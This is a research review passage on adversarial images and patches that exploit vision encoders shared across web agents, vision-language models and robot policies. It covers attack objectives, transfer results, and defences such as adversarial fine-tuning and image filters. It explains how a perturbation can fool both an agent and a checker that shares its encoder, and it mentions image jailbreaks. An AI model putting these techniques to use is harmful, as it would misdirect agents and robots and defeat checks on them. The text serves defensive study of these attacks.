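If one patch disrupts several robot policies, it may do so because they share a component. A common-mode vulnerability is a weakness in a shared component that can make several systems fail on the same input. Public vision encoders could be a source of such vulnerabilities, since developers of web agents and robots choose from a small number of them.

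### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose three systems each fail with a probability of 0.1. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose that half of each system's failure probability comes from a shared cause, which has a probability of 0.05 and makes all three fail. The other failures remain independent and rarely coincide. The probability that all three fail together is now about 0.05, or 50 times as high. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each still fails with a probability of 0.1.

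An attacker who has found an image that disturbs the shared encoder can show it whenever that is useful, so failures from this shared cause no longer depend on chance.

The same reasoning applies to a model that checks an agent's work. Suppose an altered product photo makes a shopping agent choose the wrong item in 30% of tasks, and a checker normally catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. If the photo doesn't affect the checker, 3% of tasks end in a wrong purchase. If the checker uses the same encoder as the agent and catches only 20% of the mistakes the photo causes, that rises to 24%. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the attacker had to target the evaluator as well as the main model. With a shared encoder, a perturbation computed for one might mislead both.

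Models that share a vision encoder do not necessarily fail on the same adversarial image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for an image computed on one encoder to work on another model. The perturbation must change the features that the target's own encoder produces, and those features must then change the target's output. If the encoders are identical and receive the image at the same size, the first condition holds automatically, but the second may not, because the projectors and language models can differ.

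### Which models have which encoder

A frozen encoder is the same network that anyone can download separately, whereas a retrained one no longer matches the public weights.

| Model | Type | Vision encoder | Frozen or retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vision-language model | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen |
| OpenFlamingo | Vision-language model | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen |
| BLIP-2 | Captioning model | EVA-CLIP | Frozen |
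| Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-language model | Its own | Trained from scratch |
| InternVL3 | Vision-language model | InternViT | Retrained |
| Kimi-VL | Vision-language model | MoonViT, which started from SigLIP | Retrained |
| OpenVLA | Robot policy | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Retrained |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Robot policy | OpenVLA's | Already retrained in OpenVLA |
| UniVLA | Robot policy | SigLIP and DINOv2, from Prismatic-7B | Unclear |
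| π0.5 | Robot policy | SigLIP, from PaliGemma-3B | Much of the model retrained |

Encoders with the same name can differ. OpenAI released one version of CLIP ViT-L/14 for images 224 pixels wide and another that it trained further at 336 pixels. OpenFlamingo uses the first and LLaVA-1.5 the second.

The newer vision-language models in the table don't use CLIP, while the robot policies all use SigLIP or an encoder derived from it. An attacker who has a model's full weights can use its encoder directly, even if it was retrained. Retraining matters when the attacker has only the original public encoder.

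### A patch optimised for features that policies share

Lu and colleagues give the most detailed argument that a patch can exploit what different policies have in common. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, uses OpenVLA to make one patch for use against other policies. They first compared the visual features that two policies compute from the same images. A linear map from one policy's features explained about 65% of the variation in the other's ($R^2 \approx 0.654$).

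Their theory assumes a relation of this kind:

$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = f_{\text{surrogate}}(x)\,A + e(x)$$

where $f$ is the vision encoder with its projector, $A$ is the linear map and $e$ is whatever the map misses. They also assume that adding the patch changes $e$ by at most some amount $\eta$. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image then gives

$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{target}} \rVert \ \geq\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta_{\text{surrogate}} \rVert - \eta$$

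where each $\Delta$ is the shift that the patch causes in that policy's features and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector.

If the surrogate's features shift by 10 units, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 2, the target's features must shift by at least 3 units. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is only 0.05, the bound is −1.5 and guarantees nothing. If two policies have identical encoders and projectors, $A$ is the identity and $\eta$ is zero, so the target's features shift by as much as the surrogate's.

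Lu and colleagues report neither $\sigma_{\min}$ nor $\eta$, so it is unclear whether the bound guarantees any shift in their experiments. The 65% doesn't settle this, because it describes how well the map works on average, while $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the direction in which the map works worst. An optimised patch may also push the features in directions that ordinary images rarely push them.

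The optimisation maximises four terms:

$$L = L_1 + 10\,L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{PAD}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{PSM}}$$

$L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the surrogate's features, so it mainly controls how far they move. $L_{\text{con}}$ has the same form as EDPA's distance term, but it compares whole images in a batch instead of squares within one image. It favors patches that make an image's features less similar to those of the clean image, so it mainly affects the direction of the shift.

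The third term concerns attention. The program selects the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most to the clean image, and rewards the patch for drawing their attention:

$$L_{\text{PAD}} = d_{\text{patch}} - 0.8\,[d_{\text{rest}}]_+ - [\,0.1 - (d_{\text{patch}} - d_{\text{top}})\,]_+$$

Here $d_{\text{patch}}$ is the increase in the share of attention that goes to the patch, $d_{\text{rest}}$ is the increase for the rest of the image, and $d_{\text{top}}$ is the largest increase for any single square outside the patch. The brackets turn negative values into zero. The last term is a penalty that applies unless the patch gains at least 0.1 more than any square outside it.

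The fourth term gives the patch a misleading meaning:

$$L_{\text{PSM}} = \log \sum_k e^{\,v\cdot p_k/0.3} - 0.5\,v\cdot t$$

where $v$ is the average feature vector of the patch, $t$ represents the whole instruction and the $p_k$ represent short phrases such as "pick up" and "left". The term pulls the patch toward whichever phrases are already closest and pushes it away from the instruction.

Before each round of patch updates, the program also takes eight steps to find a change of at most 2/255 to the image that weakens the patch's effect. It then updates the patch to work despite that change. This imitates an attack on a hardened surrogate. Images made on hardened classifiers tend to transfer better, but hardening a whole VLA model for this purpose would take too much compute.

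### How far the UPA-RFAS patches transfer

Lu and colleagues tested their patches on two forms of OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from OpenVLA's weights, and on π0. They compared them with several patches of the kind that Wang and colleagues designed to target the action output. The success rates, each from 400 LIBERO runs, were:

| Policy under attack | No patch | Simulated images: best earlier patch | Simulated images: UPA-RFAS | Real images: best earlier patch | Real images: UPA-RFAS |
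|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

The tests in the last two columns also took place in simulation. Lu and colleagues call these results "physical" in reference to the surrogate, a version of OpenVLA trained on real images from BridgeData V2.

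The patch nearly disabled one relative of OpenVLA but hardly affected π0. The comparisons don't include a random patch, so part of π0's fall from 92% to 86% may come from having any unusual object in view. The patch beat the best earlier patch on π0 by 2.5 percentage points, which is about one standard error.

The patch from simulated images also affected the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT very differently, leaving one with a success rate of 5.75% and the other with 43.50%. Both versions derive from the same encoder, so later fine-tuning can considerably change how much a patch affects a model.

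Lu and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, using patches from real images against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models. The policies' success rate was 61.50% under the full attack and 85.75% without the two feature terms. Removing the attention term, the semantic term or the small image changes raised the success rate by only 0.75 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the patch's effect therefore comes from shifting the visual features, which supports the idea that the policies share a weakness in how they represent images.

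The patch's size also mattered. In the same setting, Lu and colleagues report a success rate of 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image and 20.75% when it covered 10%. They also tested a real robot on three tasks, three times each, and it failed every time with the patch in view. They don't say which model controlled the robot, and they report no trials with a random patch, so this small test is weak evidence of how well the attack transfers.

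### Separating the encoder from the rest of the model

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share a language model and projector as well as an encoder, and they process images in similar ways. To find out which of these matters, an experimenter would have to change one and keep the others the same. Pang and colleagues came closest to this by making patches on three public vision-language models and testing the patches on OpenVLA.

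Their strongest attack moves the projected features of every square away from their clean values. It then weakens the traces of the relevant objects, attributes and positions in a middle layer of the language model. The attack measures these traces by comparing the layer's values with the vectors the model uses to output words such as "bowl". The patch covers 5% of the image and is placed at a random position.

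| Patch made on | What the model shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 68.8% |
| Random noise | | 49.0% |
| Prismatic-7B | It is the model OpenVLA started from | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | A language model from the Llama 2 family | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-based encoder | 48.7% |

The patch from Prismatic-7B lowered the success rate by about 16 percentage points more than random noise did, and the patch from LLaVA lowered it by about 5 points more. Pang and colleagues reasonably conclude that sharing a language model is not enough for strong transfer, but the experiment doesn't show that sharing an encoder would be enough either. Prismatic-7B has the same encoders, projector, language model and image size as OpenVLA, so any of these could have helped the patch transfer.

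The PaliGemma result is hard to explain by shared encoders alone. PaliGemma's encoder is related to one of OpenVLA's two, yet its patch did no more damage to OpenVLA than noise. The patch from LLaVA, which has a CLIP encoder, worked better. PaliGemma's encoder may have changed too much in training, or OpenVLA may have been able to rely on features from its other encoder, DINOv2. Testing a model with OpenVLA's exact encoders and an unrelated language model would help show whether shared encoders explain the transfer.

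The patches from Prismatic-7B also worked on UniVLA, another of its descendants. They cut UniVLA's success rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, while random noise cut it to 67.6%. The objective for Pang and colleagues' patches has no term for the arm, so a patch can disrupt both policies without the arm-specific objective that Fu and colleagues used.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often both policies would fail together. If the policies failed independently under each patch condition, both would fail in about 2% of runs without a patch, 17% with noise and 36% with the optimised patch. With the optimised patch, the true figure could be as high as 54% if the patch makes both policies fail on the same tasks. Pang and colleagues report only separate failure rates, as do the other transfer studies here, so the overlap is unknown.

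Patches made on PaliGemma, the direct ancestor of π0.5, had almost no effect on π0.5. Its success rate was 93.6%, compared with 94.6% under random noise and 96.6% without a patch. An action-targeting patch made on OpenVLA, a model from a different family, did more damage, lowering the rate to 87.7%.

Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak transfer to π0.5. Its training changed a large part of PaliGemma, and its action head may smooth out disturbances over its denoising steps. The first reason is plausible, but the second doesn't fit well with the results of *DRIFT*, in which a patch aimed at the first denoising step stopped nearly every run on π0.5. The action head may still absorb patches that don't target it.

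### Transfer between web agents

WebMirage, which makes an agent click the attacker's item wherever it appears on the page, shows a similar division between related and unrelated models. Han and colleagues optimised an image on one model and tested it unchanged on others. An attack again counted as a success only if the browser carried out the click.

| Image made on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
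| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |

Han and colleagues call the first six pairs lineages, meaning newer versions or close variants of the same model. Success ranged from 81.2% to 93.5% within lineages and from 4.5% to 23.8% across them. They point out that models within a lineage largely share encoders and preprocessing. But such models often have related training data and language-model weights too, so the high rates don't show how much the encoder contributes.

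The low transfer rates are more informative if the models share an encoder, and at least one pair nearly does. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, although in versions for different image sizes, yet only 23.8% of attacks transferred. Han and colleagues don't name the encoders of Phi-3 Vision or Mini-Gemini, so their paper doesn't show whether the other three pairs share one.

The images made the attacker's intended command more likely on every target, across lineages, even when the model didn't choose it. For OpenFlamingo, the average negative log-likelihood of the command fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If this is an average per token, as in the attack's own loss, the typical probability of each token rose from 27% to 68%. Such an increase may still not change the model's choice. For example, raising the probability of the attacker's item from 10% to 40% isn't enough if the model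 gives another item 50%.

### Why images computed on an encoder fail on other models

Zhang and colleagues studied the same problem using image descriptions. They computed perturbations on a public encoder and gave the altered images to models with different encoders and language models. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the new description as no longer matching the original image.

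LLaVA-1.5 was most vulnerable when the attacker used an encoder close to its own:

| Encoder used to make the image | Strongest earlier attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 19.2% | 19.6% |

This is better evidence for the encoder explanation than the comparisons of whole models, because the language model under attack stays the same in every row. It also shows that the encoders don't have to match exactly. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejects LLaVA's descriptions of unaltered pictures, and the last row may be close to that rate.

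They attribute failed transfer to models relying on different parts of an image. For each model, they selected the most important fifth of the image squares. They then measured the overlap between two models as the number of squares in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.112 between CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA. Two random selections of this size would have an overlap of about 0.111, so knowing which squares matter most to the CLIP encoder hardly helps predict which ones LLaVA uses when it generates text.

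Squares that match a caption of the picture were a better guide, and their overlap with LLaVA was 0.223. Hiding those squares also changed the models' descriptions more than hiding the same number at random. An earlier encoder attack, VT-Attack, often missed these squares. In one picture of a person, it put much of its perturbation on the background instead of the face.

The Grounding-Driven Attack therefore obtains a caption from GPT-4o, calculates how strongly each part of the image supports it and allows larger changes where the support is strong:

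$$\varepsilon_{i} = r\,\varepsilon + (1-r)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m_{i}}{\bar m}$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest permitted change at pixel $i$, $m_i$ is the pixel's relevance to the caption, $\bar m$ is the average relevance and $r$ is the share of the budget that the program spreads evenly. The optimisation also pushes the altered image's features away from those of the clean image and the caption, giving extra weight to the squares that match each noun.

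The average budget is 8/255, but individual pixels can exceed it. With $r = 0.2$, a pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by almost 21/255. VT-Attack can't change any pixel by more than 8/255, so the comparison favours the new attack. Most of the new attack's advantage on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL came from the uneven budget. When Zhang and colleagues spread the budget evenly, their attack succeeded on 48.8% of images with LLaVA and 31.2% with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 46.0% and 31.4% for VT-Attack.

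Differences in attention explain only part of the failed transfer. LLaVA's attention overlap with CLIP ViT-B/16 was 0.109, almost the same as with ViT-L/14, but adversarial images made on ViT-L/14 worked against LLaVA much more often. Similarity between the encoders' features seems to matter separately from attention overlap.

### When sharing an encoder matters

Results on OpenFlamingo show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. Images that Zhang and colleagues made on CLIP ViT-L/14 spoiled 99.8% of the model's descriptions. WebMirage images made on LLaVA-1.5, which has a closely related encoder, produced the intended click in only 23.8% of cases. The two attacks also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues altered the whole picture, whereas a WebMirage image fills a small part of a screenshot. WebMirage also optimised its images through all of LLaVA, so they may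 depend on LLaVA's language model.

Still, the contrast makes sense, because disturbing the features is enough to spoil a description, however the language model misinterprets them. To produce a particular click, both language models must interpret the features in nearly the same way. An attacker targeting a robot often only needs to disrupt its movement, since many kinds of wrong movement make a task fail.

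Research on image jailbreaks, which are images that get a model to comply with a harmful request, suggests the same. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares image and text jailbreaks on the Prismatic models, a suite that combines public vision encoders with various language models. Image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between these models, but text jailbreaks could. The text jailbreaks transferred somewhat better between models with the same family of language model, while the vision encoder made little or no difference. Because this last finding concerns text attacks, it isn't evidence against a shared visual weakness.

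*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted image attacks transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. But InstructBLIP's developers started from BLIP-2, so the two models share more than an encoder.

An attacker without an encoder that matches the target's can partly compensate by using several others. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the image during optimisation, the Grounding-Driven Attack spoiled 80.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 81.7% of GPT-5.4's. Zhao and colleagues' attack on current commercial models also relied on several CLIP encoders. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' encoders. Encoders trained separately on similar images and captions may develop similar weaknesses. If so, using a different public encoder for a checker would offer less protection than it seems to.

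The evidence is strongest for models that share most of their starting weights. Adversarial images and patches usually transfer well between these models, and the encoder is probably an important part of the reason. Having an encoder with the same name, such as SigLIP or CLIP, is a much weaker predictor of transfer, especially once developers have retrained the encoder. An encoder hardened against attacks could also become a shared vulnerability if many developers adopted it.

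No published experiment appears to have fooled both a web agent and a robot with one image. The closest used a patch that Pang and colleagues made with LLaVA-1.5, a smaller version of a model that ran some of Han and colleagues' web agents. The patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate only about five percentage points more than random noise did, and nobody tested it on a web agent.

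## Making the vision encoder harder to fool

If an attacker can mislead a whole agent by disturbing its vision encoder, a developer can try to make the encoder harder to fool. The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains an existing encoder further on attacked images until it responds to them much as it does to clean ones.

### Training on attacked images

The new encoder has to meet two demands. An attacked image should produce the features that the original encoder computes from the clean version, and a clean image should keep the features it already had. Xu and colleagues, whose EDPA patches disrupt a robot's visual features, put both demands into the loss for their defence:

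$$L = \alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the one in training, $v$ a clean frame and $v\oplus\delta$ the same frame with a patch. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives both terms equal weight. The clean term alone would change nothing, because the original encoder already satisfies it perfectly. With the patch term alone, the encoder would never see a frame without a patch, and its clean features could drift.

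The program alternates between improving the patch and adjusting the encoder. It restarts the patch from random noise every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder doesn't just learn to resist one pattern.

The language model and action head were trained on the original encoder's features. If the new encoder produces nearly the same features from clean images, a developer can swap it in without retraining anything else or slowing the robot down.

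The encoder can't always produce the features required for an attacked image. If the patch covers the bowl, for example, the encoder has to produce the features of a bowl that is hidden from view. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder.

### TeCoA and FARE

A similar earlier method, TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023), trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs so that each photograph still matches the text for its true class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with using the resulting encoder in a vision-language model. TeCoA's training uses only the names of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort features that matter for anything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so the lengths can change freely. These changes may cause errors in a model such as LLaVA, which uses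 the vectors without rescaling them to a standard length.

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, doesn't use text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Projected gradient descent searches within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ for the altered image $z$ whose features lie farthest from the original features of the clean image $x$. Training then moves the features of $z$ back toward those original features. The loss needs only one term because the clean image is itself within the budget, so its features can't be farther from the originals than those of $z$. A frame with a patch is never identical to the clean frame, so EDPA's defence needs a separate term.

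Schlarmann and colleagues also proved a limit on how much this training can change CLIP's matching of images and captions. If an image's original vector has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

They then put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and left the rest unchanged. These are the CIDEr caption scores:

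| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

Training with the larger budget gave more protection at 4/255 but hurt performance on clean images more. Even the best encoder lost over half its caption score at that budget, though in the tests it resisted all attacks meant to make LLaVA write a particular text, such as a web link. But WebMirage and several other attacks on web agents use a budget of 16/255, four times as large, so these results don't show that FARE would protect a shopping agent.

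Later methods include SimCLIP, which also hardens CLIP without labels, and several defences for robot policies.

### EDPA's defence on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested their hardened encoder in OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites. The table gives task failure rates:

| Patch in view | Original encoder, average | Hardened encoder, average | Hardened encoder, LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
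| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% | 50.2% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% | 91.2% |
| Direction | 97.4% | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Discrepancy | 97.4% | 78.3% | 97.4% |

The average failure rate fell by 34.2 percentage points under EDPA, 36.0 under the direction patch and 19.1 under the discrepancy patch. Training did not include the last two patches, so the encoder's resistance extended beyond EDPA. Random noise became almost harmless. But with an optimised patch in view, the robot still failed most of its tasks, including at least 86.7% of the long ones.

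Xu and colleagues report that clean failure rose by 1.6 points, which is close to the difference in the table. That average combines a rise from 12.0% to 17.3% on LIBERO-Object with a fall from 26.9% to 22.8% on LIBERO-Goal. Hardening probably didn't make the robot better at the Goal tasks. A later study measured a clean failure rate of only 20.8% on those tasks with the original encoder. With that study's baselines, the average increase would be about 3.6 points.

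### Making new patches for the hardened encoder

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so a patch computed on the original encoder may stop working simply because it was fitted to the old weights. An attacker who obtains the hardened encoder can repeat the optimisation and find the weaknesses that remain. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their patches on the hardened encoder. If they used old patches, the failure rates they report could be much lower than those such an attacker would cause.

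Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested EDPA's defence both ways on OpenVLA-OFT, with 500 runs per condition and patches in both camera views. Their success rates correspond to these failure rates:

| Suite and encoder | No patch | Patch made on the original encoder | Patch made on the encoder under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, original | 2.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
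| Goal, hardened | 3.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Long, original | 6.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Long, hardened | 7.4% | 14.8% | 56.2% |

The defence looks nearly complete against the old patch on both suites. With a new patch, most of the protection remains on Goal, but the robot fails more than half of the long tasks. Small errors have more time to add up in those tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

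The same study tested old patches on OpenVLA with the same defence and found failure rates of 39.6% on Goal and 72.4% on Long. Xu and colleagues' rates were higher, at 73.9% and 91.2%, so they may have optimised new patches for their test, though differences in training could also explain the gap.

### A patch with a different objective

An attacker can also optimise the patch for a different goal. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch called AGSD, which disrupts the visual features and also draws the attention of the model's action tokens to itself. OpenVLA with EDPA's defence failed 96.6% of runs on average when an AGSD patch was in view, so the defence had given the encoder little resistance to this attack.

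Their own defence, SARF, also changes only the encoder. Training uses the original model as a teacher. One loss term keeps the features pointing in the same direction as the teacher's, a second makes the action tokens attend to the same parts of the image as in the teacher, and a third preserves the similarities between image squares that matter for the instruction.

After SARF training, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 28.6% under AGSD patches re-optimised against the hardened model. Without a patch, it was 23.5%, compared with 23.2% before training. On LIBERO-Long, the AGSD patch raised the failure rate only from 46.6% to 56.8%.

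This is a much stronger result than EDPA's defence achieved, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence. AGSD is the only attack for which they report new patches against SARF, and they kept its objective the same. They don't specify which patches they used in training. An attack that targets the finished actions might expose weaknesses that AGSD misses.

On LIBERO-Spatial, removing the attention term from the defence raised the failure rate under AGSD from 17.0% to 87.5%. Removing the term that keeps the features close to the teacher's raised the failure rate on clean images from 14.4% to 31.6%, which supports the requirement that clean features change little.

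On a real PiPER arm, the undefended policy succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed AGSD patch. EDPA's defence raised success with the patch to 40.7%, and SARF raised it to 65.0%. The results don't include the defended policies without a patch, so it is unknown whether either defence lowers the real arm's success rate when there is no attack.

### The cost in clean task success

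In simulation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured what EDPA's defence costs three policies. The table gives success rates without any patch:

| Policy | Goal, before | Goal, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 79.2% | 77.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| π0 | 93.8% | 92.2% | 81.0% | 78.6% |

The losses range from 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Any one could be due to chance, but all six go in the same direction, so there is probably a small real loss.

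These figures come from training the encoder alone. Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA instead trains the whole policy, but it optimises changes to actions rather than to images. It uses projected gradient descent to search for the small change to a recorded movement that most raises π0's flow-matching error. The policy then learns from both the original and the changed movement. It also learns to produce the same movement when the image is disturbed or the instruction is reworded. RobustVLA tracks which disturbances do the most harm and trains on those more often.

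Guo and colleagues train the whole policy, keeping π0's ordinary loss to protect performance on clean inputs. This raised average success on their benchmark of 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. None of the disturbances was an optimised image, so the results don't show whether this training would stop an adversarial patch.

LIBERO's clean tasks may also miss some of the harm. *VLA-Retain* (2026) reports on VLA models tuned for one visual disturbance, either a moved camera or sensor noise. Every model tuned for the moved camera, and four of the five tuned for noise, became worse at handling at least one other disturbance, even after subtracting any change on the original tasks. Training on a broad mixture gave better overall results, but each model still got worse in some respect. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) similarly describes VLA models that become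 robust to changes in lighting but insensitive to colour. Both results suggest checking a hardened robot on more than its usual tasks, though neither concerns adversarial patches.

### When hardened encoders share weaknesses

Hardening can leave different encoders open to the same images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary CLIP and three hardened versions, leaving the projector and language model unchanged. They used 500 questions about images that every version answered correctly without an attack. They altered each image using one encoder, with a budget of 4/255, and counted any wrong answer as a success:

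| Image made with | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Images made with CLIP almost never fooled a hardened encoder, succeeding on at most 0.8% of questions even at 16/255. But images made with FARE, which is itself hardened, fooled SimCLIP nearly as often as images made for SimCLIP itself, with a success rate of 33.4% at 16/255. They also fooled ordinary CLIP 31.0% of the time at this budget, so an attacker could use a hardened encoder to prepare images for both hardened and ordinary encoders.

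The absolute rates are low partly because Wang, Zheng and colleagues deliberately used a simple attack. At 4/255, a stronger attack by Schlarmann and colleagues left LLaVA with ordinary CLIP unable to answer any of their test questions from the same dataset, VQAv2. The differences between encoders are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that hardening removes many of an encoder's scattered sensitivities, leaving it sensitive mainly to the meaningful parts of an image, and that these remaining sensitivities are similar across hardened encoders. They mapped the pixels that most affected each model's error and found that the hardened encoders' maps resembled one another but not CLIP's. The three encoders' shared origin in CLIP ViT-L/14 may also matter. Among hardened image classifiers with four different designs, adversarial images made using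 one classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, but fooled the classifier they were made on 14% to 42% of the time.

If many developers adopted FARE, each agent would probably be harder to fool than with ordinary CLIP. In this test, attacks made for the agent's own encoder succeeded 35.0% of the time against CLIP and 13.8% against FARE. But FARE's weights are public, so an attacker could prepare one image to use against all these agents. Keeping a hardened encoder private might not help much if it resembles a public one. A checker that uses SimCLIP might also add little protection to an agent that uses FARE, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the same image fooled both.

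Robot developers could create a similar situation by reusing a defence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted an encoder's original weights from its hardened weights and added the difference, as an update, to the encoder of a policy trained for other tasks. The update from LIBERO-Spatial cut OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate on Goal under old EDPA patches from 77.8% to 12.8%, without any adversarial training on Goal. This works only between encoders with the same design and starting weights, and attacks also tend to transfer well between such models. The study optimised new patches separately for each policy, so it doesn't show whether one new patch would defeat every policy given the same update.

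## Defences around the model

Developers can also leave the vision encoder unchanged and defend the system around it. They can filter the incoming image, compare it with other information, train the agent as a whole to resist attacks, or check an action before the agent takes it. For a robot, they can also limit what the arm can do.

### Filtering product images

Han and colleagues tested several defences, including image filters, against WebMirage, their attack that makes a web agent click the attacker's item. They applied the filters to every product photo on the page because a website wouldn't know which one an attacker had altered.

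| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| WebGuard | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Consistency Check | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebSentinel | 86.5% | 98.6% |

The completion rate starts at 100% because the tests include only tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

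The attack still succeeded at least three times in four after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, or blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. The optimisation already includes the agent's resizing of the screenshot, which may favour pixel changes that survive some loss of detail.

Adding random noise as large as the perturbation doesn't erase it, because random changes mostly cancel inside the model. Strong noise halved the attack's success, but it also hid details that the agent needed to tell products apart.

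Han and colleagues don't report any images optimised to survive these filters. An attacker who knows that a site compresses its photos could include compression in the optimisation, so the filters would probably protect less than the table suggests.

### What the agent-level defences monitor

WebSentinel searches the page's text for injected instructions, but WebMirage changes only pixels. Consistency Check captions each image separately and compares the captions with the agent's own interpretation. Both the caption and the interpretation may still describe an altered photo of a red blanket as a red blanket, so there may be no contradiction to find. WebGuard rates the risk of a proposed action, but clicking a shop listing is an ordinary action regardless of the seller.

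A checker can catch a wrong click only if it can identify the item the user should get. A program could do this by comparing prices in the page's text if the user asked for the cheapest blanket, but it would have no basis for picking one if four blankets suited the request equally well.

Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage, which makes the model output the attacker's element label. They replaced the usual labels with new random codes, such as D7F3C9, at every step, so the attacker can't know the codes when preparing the image. On 630 retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the completion rate without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%.

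Much of this apparent protection may come from the agent's inability to use the codes. With LLaVA-1.5, the agent completed 10.8% of tasks without an attack, and the attack succeeded in 11.8%. With MiniCPM-o, the figures were 5.3% and 5.5%. On these two models, the attack succeeded about as often as the agent completed tasks without an attack. Han and colleagues suggest training models to use random labels, but it is unknown whether the defence would still stop the attack after such training.

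### Warnings, paraphrases and separate captions

Wu and colleagues tested defences on the GPT-4o agent that reads LLaVA's captions. Their captioner attack, which makes LLaVA write a false caption, had succeeded in 31% of tasks.

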